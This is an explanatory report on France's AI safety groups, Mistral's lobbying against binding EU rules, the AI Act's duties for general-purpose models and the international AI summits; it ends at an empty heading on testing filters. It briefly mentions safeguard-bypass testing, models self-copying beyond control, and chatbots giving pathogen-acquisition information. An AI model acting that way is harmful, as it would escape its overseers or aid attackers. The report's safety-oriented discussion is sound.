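# French AI safety organisations, national-champion politics and the 2025 Paris AI summit

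## The groups, the government and the summits: background

France has a handful of organisations that want limits on the most powerful artificial intelligence, and a president, Emmanuel Macron, who wants France and Europe to build it faster. The association Pause IA called a march in Paris for 14 November 2026 to demand an international treaty against the AI race, as Boero reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris* (2026). The route, given in L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l’IA*, led from the American embassy past the Chinese one to the Trocadéro, and the organisers addressed their demand to Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were due to meet in China days later. On 2 December the French presidency announced a "sovereign" AI research laboratory. According to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), seven European governments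 and the European Commission will pool public computing power and private investment to create it. The two camps share some ground, though. On 9 November the Élysée had also published its *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), an appeal for advanced AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

### What "AI safety" means, in English and in French

AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Such harm could come from people using a model to mount an attack, for instance with a biological weapon, or from people losing control of the system itself. AI ethics deals more with issues such as discrimination, privacy and working conditions. The two fields overlap, but ethics was established in France long before safety. In *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit*, Dana, Ségerie and Berthet observed in 2023 that French universities already approved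 of AI ethics, and hoped that safety research could gain the same approval.

People can therefore be very worried about AI and still have little interest in the safety groups' agenda. Anne Bouverot, the main organiser of the Paris summit, was chiefly concerned about bias, discrimination and concentrated power, according to *Introduction to French AI Policy*, a mid-2024 overview whose author moved in AI safety circles and worked with the French government. Hiatus is further from the government. It is a coalition of French civil society groups that formed just before the summit to resist the mass deployment of AI. Its manifesto, La Quadrature du Net's *Launch of the Hiatus Coalition, to Resist AI and its World* (2025), condemns the technology's human and environmental harm and the tech industry's hold over public policy.

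Cybersecurity, the protection of computers and networks against intruders, overlaps with AI safety when a model can itself find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos model did this well enough in 2026 to cause reactions "from panic to denial", in the words of the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, an official advisory council. The council's note *IA et cybersécurité* (2026) treats the news as part of the old contest between attack and defence. A cybersecurity agency can competently do the same without taking a position on loss of control over AI.

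The French language makes the distinctions harder to keep. English separates safety (against accidents and unintended harm) from security (against attackers). French has *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but speakers do not match them consistently to the English pair. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) calls itself the French Center for AI Safety in English, and a footnote to its launch announcement explains that "safety" usually becomes *sécurité* and "security" *sûreté*. But *cybersécurité* is security in the English sense, and French nuclear engineers use *sûreté* for the prevention of accidents. *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?*, from CeSIA's own newsletter, also uses *sûreté* to translate "safety" in the title of the International AI Safety Report. The presidency's November appeal has only *sécurité* in its French title but "safety and security" in English. A French official's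 promise of *sécurité de l'IA* can therefore mean keeping hackers out or keeping a model under control, and what the official's institution tests and funds is a better guide to the aim than the phrase itself.

### The groups

Most of the French safety groups have roots in EffiSciences, a non-profit that began in January 2022 and works on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. In mid-2023 it had four employees and about 20 volunteers. Its AI unit taught accredited courses at leading universities and ran ML4Good, a ten-day training camp. Dana and colleagues report that the unit reached 700 students in a year, 30 of whom were working towards careers in AI safety.

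CeSIA began in March 2024 as an offshoot of EffiSciences. It combines teaching, technical research and policy advice, and had eight employees and three freelancers when it announced its launch. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, previously ran the AI unit at EffiSciences. His 2026 CV lists a team of seven working on French policy, European policy and international agreements. The centre had become more ambitious without adding staff. In *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006* (2026), a recruitment notice for three posts, CeSIA set itself 18 months to build the institutional capacity to replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones.

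SaferAI, which started in 2023, is narrower and more technical. Its founder, Siméon Campos, had also co-founded EffiSciences, and now sits on SaferAI's board, according to the OECD profile *Siméon Campos*. Henry Papadatos runs the organisation as executive director. BlueDot Impact's *Inside SaferAI* sets out its work in 2026:

- estimating the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control;
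- advising AI companies on risk management, and rating them on it in public;
- drafting European and international technical standards;
- advising on policy.

Both organisations rely largely on philanthropy. CeSIA names its main funders, including Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. SaferAI told a grant-maker on the funding platform Manifund that its money came from institutional and private donors in AI safety, but that it could not publish a detailed list. This limited disclosure is slightly at odds with its programme of public ratings.

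The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab is a non-profit in Puteaux, just west of Paris. makesense's *General-Purpose AI Policy Lab* describes its speciality as the security and international coordination problems raised by the most advanced models. Much of this work concerns loss of control and ways to verify what a model can do or whether a country is keeping an agreement. The lab's co-founder and chief executive, Tom David, came from the think tank Institut Montaigne and is an appointed expert on the EU's scientific panel for AI, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Tom David*.

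Pause IA, the French association within the international PauseAI movement, does street politics. PauseAI's *PauseIA France Director (Vacancy)* describes the director's job as building up volunteers and local chapters. makesense's *Pause IA* says the association's purpose is to warn citizens and public authorities of the grave dangers of the AI race and push them to oppose it. In mid-2024 one of its activists still called the association "soon to be official".

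Some start-ups work on related problems for paying customers. White Circle, a Paris company that aims to stop AI models from misbehaving in the workplace, raised $11 million in May 2026. Its backers include leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and the French AI developer Mistral, according to Nolan's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026). Giskard, also in Paris, maintains Phare, a set of tests for how often models invent facts, show bias or produce harmful content. In December 2025 it added tests of whether users can talk a model out of its safeguards, according to Open Collective's *Phare LLM Benchmark*. PRISM Eval, which Tom David co-founded, evaluates the safety of advanced models. These firms are not part of the campaign for limits, and their work suits a government that wants AI adopted because it makes AI easier to adopt with confidence.

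The French AI safety community is small and closely connected. The mid-2024 overview put it at about 20 people and named CeSIA as the only organisation with a strong focus on reducing AI risk, overlooking SaferAI. Campos advised CeSIA at its launch, David helped with the 2023 EffiSciences report, and Segerie lists staff of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab among ML4Good's alumni. Because of these ties, several groups signing the same letter to a minister do not represent independent constituencies.

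### Who makes French AI policy

The presidency sets the direction of French AI policy. Macron hosted the Paris summit and has made AI investment a personal cause. On 14 October 2026 he devoted an entire defence council to AI, as Loupia reported in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (2026). The council is a closed meeting where the president decides military, intelligence and nuclear matters with a few ministers.

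The Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's directorate for industrial policy, does much of the detailed work. The same civil servants support French technology companies and strongly influence France's position on the European AI rules that will bind those companies. The Secrétariat général de la défense et de la sécurité nationale (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister, handles security questions. It prepares the defence councils and oversees ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. The DGE and the SGDSN jointly steer INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, which the government created in early 2025.

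The French parliament has limited say over AI rules. The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies in France without a vote in the French parliament. Parliament can also be slow when a French law is needed. Loupia notes that, almost two years after the EU's deadline, companies' cybersecurity duties still depended on a bill that the National Assembly had not debated in full session. On AI itself, parliament contributes most regularly through the two houses' joint office for scientific and technological assessment. The office produced a long report, the Sénat's *ChatGPT, et après ?*, and held a public hearing on 2 April 2026 on where AI is going, which the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 222* (2026) records.

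Outside advisers have also influenced policy. In September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee on generative AI under Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion. Its members included Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, both sceptical of catastrophic risk. The committee's 25 recommendations of March 2024 rest on the industrial argument that AI will raise productivity, and that a country without its own researchers, computing power and companies will fall behind the United States and lose influence. The committee urged France to invest at once, calling the effort "a race against time". It compared fears of AI with earlier fears of electricity and trains.

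The committee also favoured open models, which anyone can download and modify. It reasoned that models able to spread disinformation were already in circulation and that existing models did not make biological attacks easier, so further releases added little danger. CeSIA objects to French support for open models because more people could misuse future ones, and nobody could easily control them or stop them from copying themselves. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the committee was describing the models of early 2024, and it had a fair point about those. But nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it, so a policy of open release must also consider future models, and *Introduction to French AI Policy* faults the committee for not doing so.

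Its author suggested that Paris took these risks less seriously than London did because hardly anyone in France had put the case for AI safety to the government. That may be part of the reason. Commercial interest is another plausible part, since a founder of Mistral sat on the committee, and better advocacy would not remove that interest.

### The summits and the Seoul promise

The international AI summits gave the French groups a public platform and, for a time, a deadline. The figures for the first three summits come from *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

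- **Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023.** Britain invited about 100 people to discuss the safety of the most advanced models, and the declaration had 29 signatories.
- **Seoul, 21–22 May 2024.** South Korea hosted a follow-up at which 11 signatories backed a declaration and leading companies made safety commitments.
- **Paris, 10–11 February 2025.** France changed the name from "safety" to "action", drew more than 1,000 participants, and turned the agenda towards adoption and investment; 61 countries and regional blocs signed, but not the United States or Britain.
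- **New Delhi, February 2026.** More than 80 countries sent delegations, and the final declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars; the title of the newsletter issue on it, CeSIA's *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA*, adds "and zero constraint".
- **Geneva, 2027.** Switzerland is to host the fifth summit.

In Seoul, sixteen AI developers, including Mistral, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks become intolerable, explain how it would test for them, and describe the measures that would keep risks below those thresholds. If no measures sufficed, the company would not develop or release the model. Each company chose its own thresholds, however, and faced no penalty for missing the deadline or ignoring its framework, which weakened an otherwise strong promise. Many signatories did publish frameworks,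 as CSIS noted, but none presented its framework at the summit, where they talked on stage about innovation and new products.

CeSIA compares this kind of arrangement with banking before 2008, when banks calculated their own safety margins using statistical models they had designed themselves. Under a voluntary scheme, supervisors could inspect the books but could not compel changes. The comparison works as a criticism of self-regulation, but it is not evidence of how likely an AI disaster is, which is where LeCun and Mensch disagree with the safety groups.

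### What the AI Act requires of general-purpose models, and since when

The EU sets the binding rules on AI. Most of its AI Act regulates AI by use. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, like those that sort job applicants. A model like the one behind a chatbot has many uses, so the Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, with two levels of duty.

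Every provider of such a model must document how it works, give the companies that build on it the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. The second level applies to models with "systemic risk", the law's term for large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The law presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Providers must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. Open-source models at this level are not exempt.

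These duties began in stages.

| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act entered into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |

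Providers thus had a year in which the duties applied but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could not fine anyone. In July 2025, the Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out how they can comply. The rules for high-risk systems were to follow in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of EU amendments, delays them. When the Commission presented its plan to lighten the rules, CeSIA objected that providers would be free to exempt their own systems. The delay does not apply to the duties for general-purpose models, on which the French safety groups have spent most of their effort in Brussels.

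## Mistral and the French campaign for lighter AI rules, 2023 to 2026

Three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. The company builds language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and releases many of them as open-weight models, which customers can download and run on their own machines. It quickly became France's national champion in AI, a domestic company that the government favours because it serves national goals. French governments have helped Mistral with money, contracts and rules. Their position on rules put them at odds with the safety groups, because they wanted light legal obligations for the models that those groups consider most dangerous.

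### Money and contracts

Each of Mistral's funding rounds has brought in more than all the earlier ones together.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) |
| June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst (United States) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) |
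| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) |

Mistral's latest funding round valued the company at more than €21 billion, up from €11.7 billion a year earlier, according to its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Mistral counts more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC. At the time of the round, its website listed Mistral Medium 3.5, Mistral Small 4, a model that reads documents and one that generates speech among its latest models.

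Some of the €3 billion is public money. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, was already a shareholder and invested again, and the state of Luxembourg invested for the first time. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round, is the European Commission's fund, although the investment firm EQT manages it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). The Commission's AI Office therefore supervises a company in which a Commission fund owns shares, which is an awkward position for a regulator even if the two teams have no contact.

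The French state is also a Mistral customer. At a hearing on 13 January 2026, the AI minister described a programme to roll out the company's tools across the ministries (Assemblée nationale, *Audition de Mme Anne Le Hénanff*, 2026). That month the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the forces and several attached agencies access to Mistral's models. The CEA, the state research body for nuclear energy and nuclear weapons, has worked with Mistral for more than two years. On 22 June 2026 it announced that it had renewed their agreement on Maïa, an experimental generative AI platform for its 22,000 staff (CEA, 2026). A body with nuclear secrets cannot easily send its documents to an American company's servers, so the word "sovereign", which French officials use widely, has a practical meaning here.

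Direct public spending on AI has been modest. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, put it at €1.3 billion for 2018 to 2022, mostly for research, in *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). The state planned another €1.1 billion for 2023 to 2025, a third less than it had first announced, and had spent only 35% of that by mid-2025. It also had to move money towards generative AI, which nobody had planned for before ChatGPT. Le Hénanff told deputies that the state had started the momentum but could not finance everything. Mistral raised more in one round in 2026 than the state had committed to its whole AI strategy since 2018. Lighter rules cost the treasury nothing, which makes them an attractive way for a government short of money to help AI companies.

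Another Paris start-up, AMI, built around Yann LeCun, raised €900 million in spring 2026, which the subtitle of CeSIA's *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions* (2026) rounds up to a billion. AMI wants to develop AI that understands the physical world instead of only predicting text. LeCun and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, the sceptics on the 2023 committee on generative AI, now each have a well-funded company in Paris.

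### Autumn 2023: three governments against binding rules

The Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI by use and barely covered models without a fixed purpose. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for developers of "foundation models", which the final law calls general-purpose AI models. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* describes these as a duty of due diligence, under which companies would have to show that they had done everything they could to reduce risks to fundamental rights, checked their training data for bias, and lowered their environmental impact. Parliament's draft also named foreseeable risks to health and safety.

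Within weeks, some 150 European companies signed an open letter warning that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. The letter's three initiators were the chairman of Airbus, a German venture capitalist and Cédric O.

O was France's digital minister until 2022 and then joined Mistral as an adviser and shareholder. As minister, he told a conference in New York that Europe needed more regulation, even if that meant a different framework from the American one. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, calls him Mistral's main lobbyist and says Macron listened to him. It reports that the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and it repeats press reports that his Mistral shares had earned him €23 million. According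 to PYMNTS, Catherine Morin-Desailly said in the Senate that O and Mistral had influenced the government's position in an attempt to weaken the bill.

Mistral had only 22 employees but remarkable access to policymakers. Its representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded. It opened a lobbying office that summer, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). Macron also invited Mistral to dinner at the Élysée with Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and the country's leadership had made an announcement based on it the next.

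In October, officials from France, Germany and Italy met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation. After the meeting, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI, according to Social Europe. In mid-November the three governments set out their position in a non-paper, an informal, non-binding document. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported it on 19 November. The three countries have nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the AI Act.

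Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) rests on one principle, that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. The governments therefore wanted binding rules for applications and a different arrangement for foundation models:

- Each developer would publish a model card, a description of the model's capabilities and limits that could include its size, its intended use, and the results of tests for bias and security.
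- Developers would follow codes of conduct, based on principles that the G7 countries had agreed.
- A governance body could help write guidelines and check the cards, and companies could report each other's breaches to it.
- Nobody would face a penalty at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct themselves, the EU could create sanctions later, after an observation period and an impact assessment.

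The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". Only the model card was mandatory, and only weakly, since a developer who left one out would not be fined. The governments' objection to "un-tested norms" was stronger. In November 2023 there was no agreed method for measuring whether a model was dangerous, and a legal duty to reduce a risk is hard to enforce if no one can measure that risk.

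The three governments also opposed a "two-tier approach", in which only the most powerful models would carry extra duties. This is odd if they wanted to protect small European firms from rules written for large American companies, because two tiers would have done that. They gave no reason. Perhaps they expected Mistral to reach the upper tier soon, or feared that any binding tier would grow.

### What the December deal kept

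Parliament and the member states settled the matter in December 2023 after 36 hours of negotiation. Comparing the three positions shows who conceded what.

| | Parliament's draft, June 2023 | French-German-Italian proposal, November 2023 | Deal of December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | All foundation models | All, with no second tier | All, with a second tier for the most capable |
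| **Main duties** | Due diligence on rights, data and environmental impact | Model cards and codes of conduct | Transparency for all; risk assessment, testing and incident reports in the second tier |
| **Penalties** | Fines | None at first | Fines |

Corporate Europe Observatory sees the result as a major victory for big technology companies. It points out that most of the binding obligations Parliament had proposed disappeared, including the fundamental-rights checks, and that in early 2024 only GPT-4 exceeded the computing threshold for the second tier. Mensch told *Le Monde* that the final Act was "perfectly manageable for us". Jonas Andrulis, head of the German start-up Aleph Alpha, praised "significant improvements on the finish line".

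The French government had opposed both a second tier and immediate sanctions, but the law has both. France and its allies did obtain a narrower scope, with the heavy duties on a handful of models. The outcome was fairly good for work on severe risks, because the second tier is the part of the law that deals with them. The French safety groups could take little credit, since SaferAI was a few months old and CeSIA did not yet exist. Corporate interests also accounted for 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

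It is harder to establish how much of the French position came from Mistral. The dinner, the meetings and a former minister on the company's side are solid evidence of access. Polu's remark is about as direct as evidence of lobbying gets, although it comes from Dust's founder and does not identify the announcement. In Germany, the watchdog LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha argued for regulating applications but not models, and the government adopted the same position. Yet the Commission's 2021 draft had followed that logic before either company had anything to gain from it, and a French government anxious about American technology could have reached the same view on its own. Mistral probably made the French position firmer and became its public face, but may not have originated it.

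### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, weeks before the final parliamentary vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Microsoft would invest €15 million, and Mistral would train and distribute models on Microsoft's servers.

The timing of Mistral's partnership with Microsoft was terrible for the people who had defended Mistral as Europe's alternative to American technology. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi, cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, said several people involved in the talks had noticed Microsoft, Google and others lobbying less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already in preparation at that stage. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had acted as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under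 competition law. The suspicion about timing is reasonable but unproven, and Mistral had its own motive to fight the rules regardless of the partnership.

The €15 million investment was trivial, equal to 0.5% of what Mistral raised in September 2026. The servers and customers mattered more, because a young European developer had to go to an American company for both. This reliance weakened the claim that lighter rules for Mistral would make Europe independent. It also gave some support to the industrial argument, since dependence on American infrastructure was the problem French officials said they wanted to solve.

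Mistral has since made its own computing capacity central to its pitch. It defines sovereignty as the customer's control over data, models, computing and the systems in use. This definition leaves out ownership, which suits a company whose shareholders include Nvidia, Salesforce's venture arm and several American funds. A French ministry that runs an open-weight model on French machines has real control over it, whoever owns the developer's shares. But that control comes from open weights and local servers, and it does not mean the developer should have fewer duties to test the model before release.

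### The 2024 commission and its critics

The prime minister's committee on generative AI, whose members included Mensch and O, reported a month after the Microsoft deal. The English version is the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024). The chapter "Should we be afraid of AI?" opens with the answer "No", then calls for vigilance. The commission sorted the risks into three groups. Risks of imperfection include invented facts and bias. Under malicious use, it listed cybercrime, disinformation and biosecurity. Its diagram of systemic risks, which affect society as a whole, includes "critical emergent behavior" and "systemic accident" alongside labour market disruption.

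The commission wrote that no AI could yet outperform humans at every task, "let alone" pose an existential threat. It called such prospects hypothetical and said they could not be the "alpha and omega" of French policy.

The commission told its readers that dozens of AI experts and public figures had declared the risk of human extinction a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear conflict. A French counter-report's charge that the commission ignored experts' warnings is therefore false if read literally. The commission also made recommendations much like those of safety groups. It concluded that France must acquire the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems so that it can anticipate new risks, and it proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

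The accusation is stronger as a complaint about how the commission handled the warning. The declaration on extinction is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023 with hundreds of signatories. The report's footnote instead cites the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked developers to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The declaration names a priority but doesn't call for a pause, so a reader who followed the reference would find a different argument from the one in the report. The error is small, but in a report that drew on hearings with 600 experts and stakeholders, it suggests that nobody had studied the warning closely.

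The commission answered a worry about future systems mostly with facts about existing ones, a weakness its case for open models shared. On biological weapons, it relied on a study by the research institute RAND, which had tested the models of the time. Elsewhere it predicted that machines would overtake people in more and more fields, but that this superiority "will not be sudden". A gradual change would give governments time to react only if they were measuring it, so the commission's proposal for a national evaluation capacity was a better response to the experts than its chapter on fear.

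The commission's spending plans were much more detailed. It asked for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years and a €10 billion fund for AI companies. It noted that 68% of French people wanted a pause in AI development, and used the figure to introduce its comparison with old fears of trains and electricity.

### The campaign for delay

In early July 2025, with the AI Act already law, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and ASML, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. The pause would have covered both the duties for high-risk systems, due in August 2026, and those for general-purpose models, which were only weeks away. Their best argument was that the technical standards for complying with the high-risk rules were late and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models had not yet come out. The Commission refused any pause,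 and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule in August. ASML led Mistral's next funding round in September.

The request for more time on high-risk systems was much more successful. On 18 November 2025, at their summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany backed a one-year delay to those rules. The next day the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, which proposed to link the rules' start date to the availability of standards. They would apply by December 2027 at the latest for sensitive uses such as recruitment, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

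In its policy playbook for Europe, Mistral proposes something very close to this as a general principle, that no new rule should apply until the standards and guidelines for it exist. The company also wants the EU to remove overlaps between the AI Act and six other digital laws, create a single portal for reporting incidents, and let developers of general-purpose models test them under a regulator's supervision. Most of this is sensible, since filing one incident report instead of three does not increase any severe risk. Making standards a condition is more doubtful. Companies' own engineers do much of the work in standards committees, so an industry that dislikes a law could postpone it by working slowly.

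The package that EU lawmakers adopted in 2026 delays the high-risk duties but keeps those for general-purpose models in place. This gave the companies a large part of what they had asked for in 2025, a part that France had publicly supported. CeSIA, which had attacked the proposal, failed to prevent the delay. The survival of the general-purpose duties suited CeSIA and SaferAI, but it is weak evidence of their influence. The Commission had already refused to suspend those duties in July 2025, before they took effect, and they were in force by the time it drafted the package.

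Delay also hurts companies that prepared early, which its supporters seldom mention. Le Hénanff told deputies that French companies need regulatory clarity and stability to grow. A firm that had hired staff and rewritten its procedures for August 2026 got neither, and it had spent money that its slower competitors could keep.

### The industrial argument and the reply

The case for lighter rules begins with dependence on American companies. In 2024, according to the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a single American company held 80% of the market for designing graphics processors, the chips that train AI, and three American companies had two-thirds of the data-centre market. Europe had three of the twelve companies with a model in a leading accuracy ranking. Americans invested 20 times as much in AI as the French did, or three to four times as much relative to the size of the economy.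 The commission thought the same thing had happened to France with the internet. Between 2001 and 2022, while the United States built the large internet companies and Europe mostly bought from them, wealth per head grew by 29% in the United States and 14% in France.

On this view, a country that buys all its AI abroad loses income and risks having its suppliers raise prices or cut off access, possibly on a foreign government's orders. It can also do little about safety, because it has no laboratory to inspect and few engineers who know how such models work. Le Hénanff argued in January that a nation without control of its digital foundations exposes itself to lasting, sometimes irreversible dependence. If she is right, every month that a European developer spends on paperwork also harms security.

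Another argument is that complying with the same rules takes a larger share of a small firm's budget, because a company needs lawyers, documentation and tests whether it has 50 employees or 50,000. Mistral AI adds that a European start-up has to expand across 27 national markets with different rules, and that Europe accounts for 5% of the world's venture capital funds, compared with 52% for the United States. An American rival can spread the costs of European compliance over worldwide sales, so strict rules may protect the incumbents they were meant to restrain.

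The last part of the argument concerns open models. A hospital or ministry can run one without sending data to anyone else, adapt it to its own work and keep using it if the developer goes bankrupt. Outside researchers can examine it, and the commission thought this wider group of contributors could make AI safer. A developer that gives a model away earns little from each user, so it could decide that publication is not worth the legal risk.

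The safety groups accept much of this diagnosis but reply that it does not apply to the duties they defend, which fall on only a few providers. Training a model above the law's threshold for systemic risk costs tens of millions of euros, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model is far below that threshold. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, even a company that retrains an existing model normally becomes a provider in its own right only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Mistral was a good example of a small firm that heavy duties could crush when it had 22 people in 2023, but it no longer is, since it raised €3 billion in 2026 to train powerful models and SaferAI rates it on risk management alongside the American laboratories.

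The groups can also use the argument about small firms to support rules for developers. Somebody has to find out whether a model will help an attacker or behave unpredictably, and the developer is in the best position to do so because it has access to the training data and to versions that nobody else has seen. If the law spares the developer, the bank or clinic that uses the model has to do the work, or nobody does it. Far more French businesses use AI than train large models, so a rule that reduces Mistral's work can create more for them. Italy, France and Germany partly conceded the point in 2023 when they asked for a "flow of information in the value chain".

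The reply on cost is convincing for general-purpose models but much less so for high-risk systems, where the duties reach thousands of ordinary companies. Falling computing costs also weaken the reply, because a fixed threshold will catch more developers each year unless the Commission raises it. Mistral is also still much smaller than Google, so the same safety tests take a larger share of its budget.

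The disagreement about open models is about control as well as cost. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can watch for abuse and switch off a dangerous feature, but it can do neither once other people have downloaded the weights. Mistral's main promise to its customers is that they, not Mistral, will have control. For a ministry with confidential files, this is the best reason to buy from a French company. The same promise worries CeSIA, because someone who wants to attack that ministry may also download the model.

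## CeSIA: from student courses to a policy centre

CeSIA's founders taught students for two years before they tried to influence ministers. Their first organisation, EffiSciences, wanted French scientists to work on the century's most urgent problems and began by asking universities for teaching time. ENS de Lyon is one of the selective state schools that train many French researchers. Its programme scheduled 45 minutes one morning for EffiSciences to introduce "recherche impliquée", or engaged research, followed by sessions on climate change and biological risks (ENS de Lyon, 2023).

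### Bootcamps, a course and a textbook

The most productive activity was ML4Good (Machine Learning for Good). Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees would rent a house in the countryside for ten days. Applicants needed a year of higher education with some mathematics and, according to EffiSciences's programme, a wish to improve the world. The trainees began with the basics of PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning, then built a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, from scratch. In the evenings they discussed the literature on AI risk. A place cost about €900, far less than at the American course that had inspired the camp.

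All the figures on results come from the organisers. By mid-2023 two French camps had trained 36 people, and Dana and colleagues counted 16 of them as "highly involved" in AI safety. They estimated that the camps had added the equivalent of 7.4 full-time workers who would otherwise have done something else. Nobody can check this estimate without a comparison group, and students who chose to spend ten days in a country house studying AI safety were probably already interested in it.

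Groups in Switzerland and Germany soon copied the camp. By the time CeSIA announced its launch, it counted more than ten repeats, some paid for by the EU's Erasmus+ programme. At that point it was handing the camps over to a separate organisation that aimed to run ten a year. Segerie puts the total at more than 20 by early 2026, in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere.

Segerie's CV also lists former trainees, without names or numbers, at the EU's AI Office, at Mistral and at LawZero, the non-profit of the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. People trained at the camps have therefore joined both the regulator and the French company it regulates. Segerie also writes that "hundreds of professionals" have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good, which seems high. Twenty camps of the original size would have trained 360 people, of whom 160 would have become highly involved if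 the share had stayed the same. The 2023 definition of involvement was also broad enough to include writing blog posts. The university courses may account for some of the difference.

The main university course is the Turing Seminar, which EffiSciences taught at ENS Ulm in Paris and in the MVA, a master's degree in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. It had ten two-hour sessions and about 1,000 slides, starting with what current AI could do and ending with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Forty students attended in the first year. Afterwards, five wanted to learn more and two agreed to teach the next edition. Dana and colleagues admitted that the seminar "hasn't been a very efficient way of engaging people", partly because top students wanted internships in France and could find none in AI safety. They kept it because an accredited course gave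 them standing with the universities. A later funding proposal on Manifund reports 100 master's students in one year.

CeSIA's launch announcement described the seminar as the only accredited course of its kind in France "and the first one in continental Europe since 2022?" The question mark is in the original, but Segerie's CV lists the seminar as the first in the EU without qualification. The claim about France is more useful, because accreditation lets students at two of the country's best schools earn credits for studying a subject that French academia had mostly ignored.

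The AI Safety Atlas grew out of the seminar. Most courses in the field gave students links to blog posts and papers, each of which assumed knowledge of several others, so Segerie and his co-authors decided to write one continuous text. By early 2025 it had nine chapters and more than 600 pages. Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas* reports over 400 student users in six months, most of them on courses that CeSIA's own people founded or teach, at ML4Good and the two ENS schools. The University of British Columbia's student group had no such tie and chose the book for a second round of its course, which is better evidence of quality. Segerie now puts the number of students at more than 1,000. The work depended on one full-time author. A regrant from the programme director Ryan Kidd and the American foundation Open Philanthropy had paid for that author's first six months, and the team was asking for between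 €47,000 for six months and €183,000 for a year to continue.

Alejandro Acelas, who planned to use the chapter on risks in his own bootcamp, commented on that appeal. He liked the accompanying talk but objected to how it presented two biosecurity experiments. The talk reported that chatbots had told students how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, but left out that the plans contained critical errors. It also said that student teams had got past the screening at companies that sell DNA, without mentioning that a leading expert had advised them. Both omissions made the risk look larger. Many such omissions would damage a group whose standing rests on being the technically informed party.

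### BELLS: testing the filters

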